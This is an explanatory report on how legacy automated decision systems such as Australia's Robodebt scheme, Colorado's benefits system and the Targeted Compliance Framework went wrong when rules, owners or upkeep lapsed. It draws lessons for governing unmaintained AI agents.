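# Legacy automated decision systems as a precedent for unmaintained AI agents

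## Automated systems that run without upkeep, and why they go wrong

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people or transactions by applying rules or a model. Tax offices, welfare agencies, banks, stockbrokers and airlines all run such systems. Many stay in service for decades, during which legislatures amend the law, the programmers retire, and the software's original purpose may disappear. In the last few years firms have also begun to use AI agents, which work through tasks by themselves and act on other systems. If agents can end up running with nobody in charge, the older systems provide a long record of what happened afterwards, which agents are too recent to have.

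An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and accounts, with limited human direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 widely used products, required an agent to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change things in its surroundings, and cope with vague instructions. For example, an agent can read a complaint, look up the order, issue the refund and send a reply, whereas a chatbot would only draft the reply.

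Business agents in particular get most of their human attention during setup, when someone sets their triggers, permitted actions and limits on a design screen. On six of the 30 products, an event such as a new email or a database change can then start the agent, and no human takes part in the task. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30, and on some business platforms the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. They worked from public documents, so undocumented stop controls may exist.

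Early evidence suggests that firms abandon agents without disabling them. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the vendor Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. The 180-day figure is better evidence of abandonment, because an agent on a quarterly schedule can look idle at 60 days and still be doing its job. The idle agents kept their credentials, the keys and passwords that let them into other systems, and an outsider could have started about a quarter of them through a web address that did not verify the caller. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, said that "in most companies nobody owns it". A security vendor has an interest in such findings, and its customers are not a random sample. The Cloud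 Security Alliance, an industry body, also reported that many organisations lack a real-time inventory of their agents, based on a survey commissioned by another vendor.

An accountable owner is a named person or office with the duty to review a system and the power to stop it. An orphaned agent still runs after its accountable owner has left, died or lost interest. An ungoverned agent keeps acting although nobody responsible reviews it or is ready to stop it, even if the person who set it up still works at the same organization. Halting a system means stopping its actions at once, whether or not someone restarts it later. Retiring it means ending it permanently and by plan, which includes removing its code, credentials and scheduled tasks. Nobody had retired the idle agents in the Arrakis count.

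### Four ways of being unmaintained

A legacy system is an old system, still in use, that has become hard to change. It may work well and have a large staff looking after it, so a legacy system is not necessarily unmaintained. An unmaintained system is one that still runs although nobody keeps its rules, code or permissions in line with current law, purpose and surroundings. A system can become unmaintained in at least four ways, which need different repairs. The examples below are fictional.

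An automated system can go wrong when the law or policy changes but its code stays the same. Suppose a city sells half-price parking permits to older residents and lowers the qualifying age from 65 to 60, but nobody edits the billing program. The program will keep charging 62-year-olds full price. This difference between what a system does and what the law or policy now requires is a rule gap. Because nothing crashes, the technical staff have no reason to look for it.

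Dormant code is code that an organisation no longer intends to use but that is still installed and can still be triggered. A hospital once had a routine that cancelled all appointments at any clinic with status code 9, which meant "closed". The hospital switched to another method but left the routine installed. Six years later, a new administrator used code 9, which seemed to be unused, to mark clinics that had moved to another floor, and the old routine cancelled their appointments overnight.

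In other cases, the code still runs every month, but everyone who understood it has left. A pension fund's program adds a small correction to some payments each March. The woman who wrote it has retired, her notes are gone, and her successors cannot tell whether the correction carries out an old court settlement or is a mistake. They reasonably leave it alone, but this means that a mistake would go unfixed.

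A system can also go wrong when staff understand it but nobody is responsible for it. For example, a sales manager might set up an agent that reads complaints and grants refunds of up to $200, then leave for another company. The agent keeps running under her account. The finance department sees refunds from an authorised account, the IT department sees working software, and neither considers the refund limit its responsibility. When the company tightens its refund policy, the agent will keep granting refunds under the old one.

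### Why software goes wrong when nobody changes it

*A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) notes that software does not wear out as machinery does, but argues that large programs still need continuous repair and improvement. The question is why a program that nobody has changed should work less well now than it did last year.

Meir Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996) sets out eight laws that grew out of a study of programming at IBM in the late 1960s. They cover what he called E-type programs, which solve a problem or run an application in the real world. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) contrasts these with S-type programs, which must meet a fixed specification. A routine that sorts a list is S-type because the definition of a correct result doesn't change. A program that works out who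 qualifies for housing benefit is E-type because an election can change the rules it applies. By the first law, the people who use it must keep adapting it or it "becomes progressively less satisfactory".

The seventh law, on declining quality, explains why these systems go wrong. A program is finite because people built it with limited money and time, but the world it has to deal with has no limits. Its builders therefore rely on assumptions, such as that a claimant has one employer or that everyone has a postal address. They make some of these knowingly and others without noticing. As the world changes, partly because the program itself has changed how people work, more and more of these assumptions become false. Nobody can predict what the program will do when it depends on a false assumption, so it may suddenly misbehave after years of good service. A long clean record is therefore weaker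 evidence of safety than it seems.

Under Lehman's second law, each round of changes makes a program more complex unless someone works to simplify it. Lehman pointed out that this work leaves less effort for new features.

The evidence supports some of the laws better than others. Herraiz and colleagues compared studies of open-source software and found that all of them supported the first law, while most contradicted the second. Results on the seventh are mixed. One detailed study of Linux found that its quality, measured by a standard maintainability index, rose over time. This is weak evidence against the law, because the law predicts decline only where maintenance is lacking and Linux is heavily maintained.

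A more serious weakness for this report is that the studies mostly followed software that kept changing. One sample of 8,621 projects came from a hosting site with many abandoned projects, which Herraiz and colleagues discounted because software that has stopped evolving is not E-type. There is therefore good evidence that successful projects keep changing, but very little about programs that an office keeps using without changing them. Lehman's best early data set had some twenty points, and he admitted that "a strong intuition" had played a part in the choice of the word "law". The proposed mechanism is still persuasive, though it gives no rate of decline. Under it, decline comes from a failure to adapt the software, so an old system that competent staff keep adapting is not a counterexample.

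Agents may avoid part of the problem. A conventional program applies the refund limit that someone typed in years ago, whereas an agent told to follow company policy can look up the current policy. But the agent's instructions, its permissions and the list of systems it can reach stay the same until somebody edits them.

### Why a human in reserve may not help

Having a person watch the system and step in when needed is a common but weak safeguard against these problems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and occasionally flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, chiefly monitoring the equipment and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and an operator who once ran the plant by hand and has since only watched it may have become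 a beginner again. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

Monitoring an automated system is as hard as taking over from it. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but the operator can copy figures into it without taking them in. If the firm installed a computer because it can decide faster and use more information than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they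 look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is a five-page argument based on other people's experiments, and it concerns operators at control panels, where minutes or seconds counted. A benefits office has more time, but its staff seem no less likely to lose their skills. A caseworker who has never calculated an entitlement by hand is poorly placed to notice that the computer's figure is wrong. An agent's accountable owner must have the power to stop it, though someone with full authority to do so may have no idea how to do the agent's work in the meantime. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive, and recognised that some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, need stabilising instead.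 An agent halfway through a batch of payments might also need stabilising.

### Rules that were wrong from the first day

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, showed that a government system can depart from the law as soon as it launches. Programmers who turn a statute into code have to interpret it, and they seldom know the policy field. They may also prefer yes-or-no questions, which are easy to code. Her example is the American food stamp programme, which helps poor households buy food. Unemployed adults without children could receive food stamps for three months, subject to six exceptions that referred to further layers of exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The shortened rule then in effect becomes policy for everyone the system handles, although no legislature passed it and the public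 had no chance to comment.

Her main case is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004. By April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. A newspaper reported this problem in May 2005, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007. Another rule cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Other errors gave benefits to people who didn't qualify, such as college students who received food stamps without working the 20 hours a week that federal law required. The error rate in food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. Caseworkers entered fictitious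 data to get around the faults.

The system was new and state programmers were working on its rule tables throughout, so this was not neglect in the ordinary sense. A rule gap in an old system may likewise have been there from the start, and blaming it on missing upkeep requires knowing that the code once matched the law. The remedy that Lehman's first law suggests, constant adaptation, carries its own risk, because every amendment to a statute has to be translated into code, and each translation can introduce errors. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Ryan Calo and Citron (2021) later took the criticism further, arguing that agencies which automate give up the expertise and nimbleness that justify their authority.

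People could at least list Colorado's errors, because the rules were written in readable tables. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, describes understaffed state agencies that are experimenting with AI for benefits. One agency claimed that its system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. Rules learned this way may not be written down in any table, so when the law changes, there may be no obvious line to correct.

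Well before the current generation of AI agents, engineers knew that machine-learning systems need upkeep. Technical debt is a metaphor from 1992 that likens a shortcut in software to a loan, with later maintenance work as the interest. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which drew on experience at Google, argued that systems that learn from data carry all the debt of ordinary code, and more because their behaviour depends on data whose sources are hard to trace. Suppose a firm renumbers its products and, to ease the change, feeds both the old and the new numbers to a model. A year later, someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, not realising that the model still relies on them for some products.

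Other teams may also feed a model's output into their own systems without telling anyone, so whoever changes the model cannot know what else will break. Sculley and colleagues called these systems "undeclared consumers". They also warned about abandoned experiments left in working code, and gave the trading firm Knight Capital as the famous example. All this is practitioners' testimony, with no count of failures, and the systems they had in mind mostly made predictions for a team that was still around to retrain them. They also suggested action limits, which would suit agents too. An action limit caps the number of bids or messages, for example, that a system may handle, and alerts a person when the system reaches the cap.

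### What an old failure can prove about agents

It is easy to think of plausible reasons why an agent might go wrong, so a stricter test is useful. A condition carries over from the older systems to AI agents if a documented case shows that it contributed to harm, and if the same condition exists in the way organisations deploy agents. Findings by Staufer and colleagues partly meet the second requirement for missing stop controls, but only a documented case can show that the lack of one has harmed anyone. Vendors' counts likewise suggest that agents are deployed with unclear ownership, but harm from this has still to be established. The Colorado case documents a great deal of harm from bad translation, but it is not evidence that missing upkeep does harm, because the system was maintained throughout.

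"Contributed to" is deliberately weaker than "caused". Large failures have several causes, and an inquiry can often show that a forgotten routine or an absent owner made a failure worse without showing that it would have been avoided otherwise. The test will also miss any danger that agents pose but older software never did.

A few well-known cases can't show how often unmaintained systems fail. Robodebt, Australia's unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts, and Knight Capital are well known because the damage was enormous. Citron thought that Colorado's invalid rules might well have stayed hidden had the failure been less catastrophic. Bainbridge noted that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, because the figures were hard to interpret and people report some types of error more readily than others. *The ironies of automation still going strong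 at 30* found the automation problems Bainbridge described still present in later cases, but it relies on published or reported cases, so it is difficult to tell how widespread the problems are.

The record leaves out small errors that nobody notices, and it also leaves out programs that nobody has opened in fifteen years but that still print correct bills. It can therefore understate or overstate how often neglected systems fail. Ten disasters could come from 50 neglected systems, a failure rate of one in five, or from 50,000, a rate of one in 5,000. Even the true rate would mean little without the rate for well-maintained systems for comparison. The Arrakis figures are shares of a known group of agents, but they measure how many sat idle or open to misuse, and nobody has counted how many of those did any harm.

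## What the Royal Commission found about Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used tax records to claim back welfare payments. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people without lawful proof that they owed it. Few failures of automated decision systems have such a full public record, because a royal commission examined this one. Royal commissions are Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry and can compel people to testify and hand over documents.

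### What the Commission had to go on

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry from August 2022. Her *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, delivered in July 2023, is more than 990 pages long. She heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and issued 380 formal notices for information or documents. The government produced over 958,000 documents in response.

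The Robodebt Royal Commission relied more on documents than on witnesses. Senior officials often could not recall conversations or advice, and the Commission explained that it quoted emails and briefs at length because direct evidence was "so lacking". Recipients' own lawyers had never seen many of these documents. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, noted that they emerged only through the Commission, after a class action against the government had already settled once.

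Holmes had the benefit of hindsight, which can make early warnings look more decisive than they did at the time. Departments receive plenty of cautious legal advice, and the inquiry did not examine how many other schemes went ahead against such advice and turned out to be lawful. The inquiry also had a political origin, since Labor had promised it at an election and the scheme belonged to the previous Coalition government. Dated emails reduce both problems because they are good evidence of what officials knew in 2014 or 2017, though they are weaker evidence of what officials believed or intended. Beach described the report as hearsay and opinion, which he could use to approve a settlement, but a trial would have had to determine what individual officials had in mind.

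Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which took evidence from more than 40 witnesses and published its findings in March 2026. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled officials of another department in 2015 while preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reported that they included Scott Morrison, the minister who took the scheme to Cabinet and later became prime minister. Holmes had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, while the NACC blamed the departments for his failure to notice. The NACC referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible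 in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient. The findings about what officials wrote and withheld are therefore much firmer than those about personal blame.

### How a year's income became a debt

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme and paid benefits under the name Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, so that people got help in the fortnights when they had no work. Employers, however, reported wages to the tax office by the year.

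Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Its officers picked about 20,000 files a year, read each one, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply details. Robodebt dropped most of this work. The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprinted the Commission's overview, which sets out the new process:

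1. Human Services obtained each recipient's annual pay, as reported by employers, from the tax office.
2. Software compared this with the income that the person had declared to Centrelink.
3. If the two did not match, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
4. If the person did not reply, accepted the employer's figure or could not document another one, the software divided the pay evenly among the fortnights in the employment period that the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year.
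5. Where the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment. The department added up the overpayments, called the total a debt and could add a 10% penalty.
6. The department took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, arranged instalments, or sent in debt collectors.

In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

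About 60% of the people in a 2015 pilot did not respond to the department's notices, far more than it had assumed. Some notices went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. The department also deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Replying did not protect people either, because many confirmed their annual pay, which was correct, without being warned that the software would then spread it evenly over the year.

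This example uses simplified rules. A warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing for the next 13. She receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight only while she is out of work. The first A$100 of income in a fortnight (the free area) does not reduce the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents (the taper). She has no income while she receives the benefit, so she is entitled to all of it and owes nothing.

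Her employer has reported A$26,000 for the whole financial year. The software divides this by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. It then subtracts the A$100 free area, halves the remaining A$900, and calculates that her benefit should have been A$450 lower.

| | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she drew | A$0 | A$500 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
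| Benefit the averaged income would allow | A$50 | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |

The supposed debt is A$450 × 13, or A$5,850. A 10% penalty would raise it to A$6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. For other people, it can overstate or understate the debt. Under the same simplified rules, a man who draws the benefit all year and earns A$200 every second fortnight should lose A$50 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$650 in total. His average income of A$100 falls within the free area, so averaging would miss the overpayment. But people who move in and out of work are especially likely to need benefits, and for someone like the warehouse worker, averaging produces a debt when they owe nothing.

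In 2014, before the launch, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. The method rarely gave the correct figure, although a difference could be small or in the person's favour. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

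### Debts, costs and compensation

Beach put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. Other counts of the people affected are higher. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the number at 526,000 when the report came out.

The scheme also failed financially. Ministers had promised that a package of welfare measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The Department of Social Services' transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* records Albanese reading out the Commission's estimate of A$971.4 million in costs against A$406.2 million in savings, a net loss of A$565.2 million. The estimate leaves out wider costs to society and predates the largest compensation payment. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class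 action settlement approved* (2026) put the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it appears to be money that the government had no right to.

The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme. It knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a letter, and was confident there were others. The government had no figures, and the Commission doubted that anyone could collect reliable ones.

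Two court challenges in 2019 stopped the averaging. A recipient named Masterton sued in February, and Human Services recalculated her debt. In March, the government's lawyers told the department that averaging had no basis in statute in a case like hers. Rather than let the court rule on averaging, the department reduced her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case. Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The minister learned of this about five weeks later, and on 19 November he announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaged tax data alone. The government settled with Amato and accepted a court declaration to the same effect, so no judge ever ruled on averaging after a contested hearing.

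A class action began on the day of the announcement. In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel the averaged debts, and in June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million on top of this. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* calculated that 54% of the people paid from the settlement received less than A$300 and one in four received less than A$50.

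In 2024, the Commission's documents led two members of the class action to seek to appeal against the first settlement and claim misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and knew of or ignored the likely harm. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people have registered. Those who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they had paid, can take A$1,000 if they show some other loss. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment, as can anyone who became mentally ill because of a close relative's death to which the debts contributed. The administrators expect to finish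 the individual payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

### Why it lasted four years

The departments had the main legal objection in writing before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. The proposal sent to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. Changing the law would have altered the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and Holmes thought Parliament and the public would have resisted.

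Later legal advice was also stopped or left in draft. In January 2017, amid widespread newspaper criticism, the acting head of Human Services asked for advice on averaging. The Commission found that the department's permanent head had the work stopped because she feared what the Ombudsman might learn. The NACC later cleared her of corrupt conduct. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department paid for the opinion but neither had it finalised nor acted on it, and the official who had commissioned it eventually left. The Commission recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they did not.

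Recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal sometimes won. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member held that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services could have sought a more authoritative ruling from a higher level of the tribunal, but it did not appeal. It corrected the individual's case as directed and kept averaging everyone else's income, although the law required officials to give due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so the next recipient with the same argument would not have known that it had already succeeded.

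The Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017 and asked for any legal advice. Social Services first withheld the 2014 opinion and supplied a new one, written that month, which defended averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed, officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to address the concern. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised technical faults but accepted that the rules reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2019 the Ombudsman removed a passage on legality from a second report after the new head of Human Services objected. The Commission also found weaknesses in the Ombudsman's own processes, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

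Recipients had to disprove the debts. Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the department had the legal power to demand payslips and bank statements from others, yet it left recipients to find their own. Some of the records went back more than five years, but the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not see what to challenge. Many paid, and when they did so without complaint, the debts looked correct to the department.

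Most of these checks depended on the departments' cooperation. Officials decided whether to finish a legal opinion, whether to apply a tribunal decision beyond the one case, and which documents the Ombudsman saw first. Officials also had strong reasons to continue, because the government had already counted the savings in its budget and staff feared delivering bad news. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with managers from early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, without effect. The departments had less control over the Federal Court, because even if Human Services erased one applicant's debt, another recipient could sue.

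### A badly managed system, but not a neglected one

Officials designed Robodebt in 2014 and 2015, when the law on fortnightly income was already in place. The gap between the scheme's rules and the law therefore existed from the first day, as in Colorado's benefits system. Staff then worked on the scheme constantly, so it was not a case of neglect. They relaunched it in February 2017, suspended averaging for some reviews until August, added a manual step before each averaged debt, and released a third version in October 2018. They also hired consultants and extended the scheme to later tax years, while ministers received regular briefings.

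The scheme was maintained, although it might seem to fit a literal reading of the definition of an unmaintained system because nobody brought its rules into line with the law. The people responsible for it had been told about the legal problem and kept the rule anyway. Much of their maintenance made the website easier to use but left averaging in place. In the three financial years from mid-2017, between 52% and 66% of debt calculations still used averaging. More maintenance of this kind would not have stopped the unlawful debts.

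Automation was only part of the problem. From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran the scheme manually with the same averaging rule. Software made it possible to apply the rule to far more people and removed most of the conversations in which an officer might have learned that someone had been out of work for half the year.

Parts of the scheme were neglected. Markers identifying vulnerable recipients, who were supposed to be spared or get extra help, could expire automatically, and the department kept using contact details that were years old. Like an orphaned agent, the Clayton Utz draft lost its sponsor and nobody took it over. These lapses made the harm worse, but the central fault was the decision to continue despite warnings. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for Australian jobseekers, is better evidence of what happens when software does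 not keep up with the law.

For AI agents, Robodebt is mainly a warning about relying on accountable owners. Ministers and department heads had the power to stop the scheme, and for years none of them did. A company that finds hundreds of idle agents can give each one a named owner, which would help with forgotten agents. Naming an owner would do little if that person gets credit for the money the agent saves and also judges whether complaints about it are serious. Someone with no stake in the savings would need to see those complaints and be able to halt the agent.

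Robodebt's practice of treating silence as an admission may also carry over to AI agents. Suppose a firm's agent emails suppliers about unexplained invoices and cancels the contract of any supplier that does not answer within ten days. If the agent has an old address for a supplier, it will treat the missing reply as an admission. Robodebt shows that such a default can do great harm when most people do not respond, but it is not evidence of how many firms set up their agents this way.

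Adding a human approval step might not help much either. The manual step of 2017 did not end averaging, because the people checking debts still worked under a rule that allowed averaging. A clerk who approves an agent's cancellations under the same ten-day rule would be in a similar position.

The comparison between Robodebt and unmaintained AI agents is weakest on detection. Income averaging was a simple, fixed rule, and newspapers were reporting obviously wrong debts within about three months of the full launch, so the debts were known to be unreliable before the royal commission. An agent that handles each case differently might leave no such pattern for outsiders to recognise, and if nobody is monitoring it, there may be no warnings like those ignored under Robodebt.

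## An Australian penalty system that ignored a change in the law

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who fail to do what the government requires of them in return for benefits. In April 2022 Parliament gave officials a choice about whether to cancel a person's payment, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. This is the clearest documented example of a rule gap, because the code had followed the law on this point until the law changed. The fault went undetected for 17 months, until lawyers came across it while advising on a different matter. Newspapers had noticed the false debts from Robodebt, another Australian welfare system, much sooner.

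Most of the evidence comes from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation based on emails and written answers from the two agencies. In 2017 the Ombudsman had accepted officials' assurances about Robodebt, but this time the investigators asked for records and noted where the agencies could not produce any.

### How the penalties work

The framework began in July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for its rules and its computer system. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, pays the benefits and decides on penalties. Private companies called providers work under government contracts. They set most people's tasks, such as job searches and appointments, and report any that people miss.

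Everyone starts in the Green Zone. A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit, which lasts six months, and moves into the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check that the tasks suit their circumstances. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. Anyone it finds capable of doing the tasks enters the Penalty Zone. There, the first task missed without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

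Few people in this position can afford to lose four weeks' income. Nearly everyone on the main unemployment payment in 2025 received A$836.50 a fortnight or less, and the Ombudsman cited research that put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

### One changed word

Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. A Services Australia officer investigated each missed task, decided whether the excuse was reasonable, and recorded the result. When an officer recorded a third failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately. This followed the law because the officer had nothing left to decide after rejecting the excuse.

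An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". Officers who rejected an excuse now also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. But nobody changed the software or the officers' procedures, so recording the failure still triggered the cancellation. This left officers no chance to consider whether cancelling was appropriate, and the Ombudsman found that they did not.

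The cancellations were unlawful because nobody made the choice that the law now required. Automation did not by itself make them unlawful, since Australian law lets DEWR use computer programs to make social security decisions. An AI agent could in principle weigh a person's circumstances, which this software could not do. But Australian courts have not settled whether officials must make every such choice personally, and the Ombudsman's guidance tells agencies to get independent legal advice before they automate one.

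A human took part in every one of these cancellations. But officers were applying the old law's test, so even one who investigated an excuse carefully could reach an unlawful decision.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), counted 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of the people using providers' services. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. The software applied the same rule to everyone at the last step, so these disparities must have arisen earlier, in the decisions by providers and officers that led to a third penalty.

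Some of the 985 unlawful cancellations might also have happened under a lawful process, so their number does not measure the harm done by the rule gap. DEWR later reviewed each one and offered compensation only where it thought an officer with a choice would not have cancelled the payment. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation 651 times. If each recommendation was for a different person, that is about two-thirds of the 964 people. This share is rough because the reviewers were reconstructing decisions from incomplete records up to three years later. Even so, the reviews show that the rule gap contributed to real harm, which is the first condition for applying the case's lessons to AI agents.

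### Everyone thought someone else had checked

DEWR's staff saw the amendment as a way to bring the law closer to what officials already did. Officials sometimes reinstated a payment soon after a cancellation, when the person turned out to have a good excuse, and "may" seemed to fit this practice better than "must". So the government stated in its notes on the bill that no processes would change. But the wording Parliament passed gave officials broad discretion, with no instructions on how to use it.

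DEWR's policy staff knew that the software cancelled payments automatically. When they told the department's lawyers what to draft, they assumed that the lawyers knew this too, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the legal effect of the new wording. The lawyers later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". The two groups would probably have found the problem if they had talked even once about what happened when an officer recorded a failure.

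Services Australia did raise the right question when DEWR sent it a draft of the bill in April 2021. It asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that existing processes would stay the same, that it understood there were no effects on Services Australia, and that the agencies could reassess if any emerged. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not show the Ombudsman any analysis of its own. The change was a minor part of a large bill, which went to Parliament a month later.

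DEWR also consulted other parts of government, including the Attorney-General's Department, but could not show the Ombudsman what it had told them. Outside lawyers reading the bill would have had no reason to worry about the software if nobody had mentioned it.

The Ombudsman's account describes no deliberate concealment of the kind the royal commission found in Robodebt. DEWR's secretary had formal responsibility for the framework throughout, but nobody was responsible for comparing the code with the statute whenever the statute changed. The Ombudsman recommended that both agencies give staff a "placemat", a short summary of who does what when drafting legislation, including who must check the automated systems. A company that names an owner for each of its AI agents could have the same problem if the owner's duties do not include rereading the agent's instructions when company policy changes.

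### Tests that took the code to be lawful

DEWR tested each new version of the software against the department's business rules, the written specifications that programmers work from. A tester who entered a third failure and saw the payment stop would have marked the test as passed. The Ombudsman found no evidence that these tests compared the software with the law.

Services Australia had a quality-checking system meant to catch decisions without a legal basis, and a team that investigated cases in which a customer had come to serious harm. Neither was likely to catch the fault, because staff believed the automatic cancellations were lawful. Under the agreement between the two agencies, Services Australia had to supply case studies on penalties only when DEWR asked for them.

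Unlike Robodebt's notices, the cancellations were also too few to stand out, averaging about 36 a month in a caseload of more than 640,000. Each one looked like an ordinary penalty, and the recipient had missed a task. To find the fault, someone had to check the code against the current wording of the Act. The Ombudsman had already told agencies to do this in its guidance on automated decisions.

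### Ten months to stop, and a pause that leaked

The outside lawyers warned DEWR in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. On 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning, DEWR's secretary paused the cancellations. The lawyers finalised their advice in September, about six months after the draft, although the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended a three-month limit in 2023. If the 985 cancellations came at a steady rate, about 350 happened between the warning and the pause.

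The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations immediately in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But he thought DEWR knew enough to act once the draft advice arrived, and had instead left job seekers to bear the risk. This criticism seems fair, since DEWR could have resumed the cancellations if the advice had proved wrong, but a person who missed rent because of a cancellation could not easily undo the damage.

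DEWR did not announce the pause. It briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024 and the next day published a note claiming it had "immediately stopped" the cancellations when the problem appeared in July. In February 2025 Services Australia was still warning a job seeker by letter that another missed task could lead to cancellation, and DEWR did not mention the pauses in its guidelines for providers until about June.

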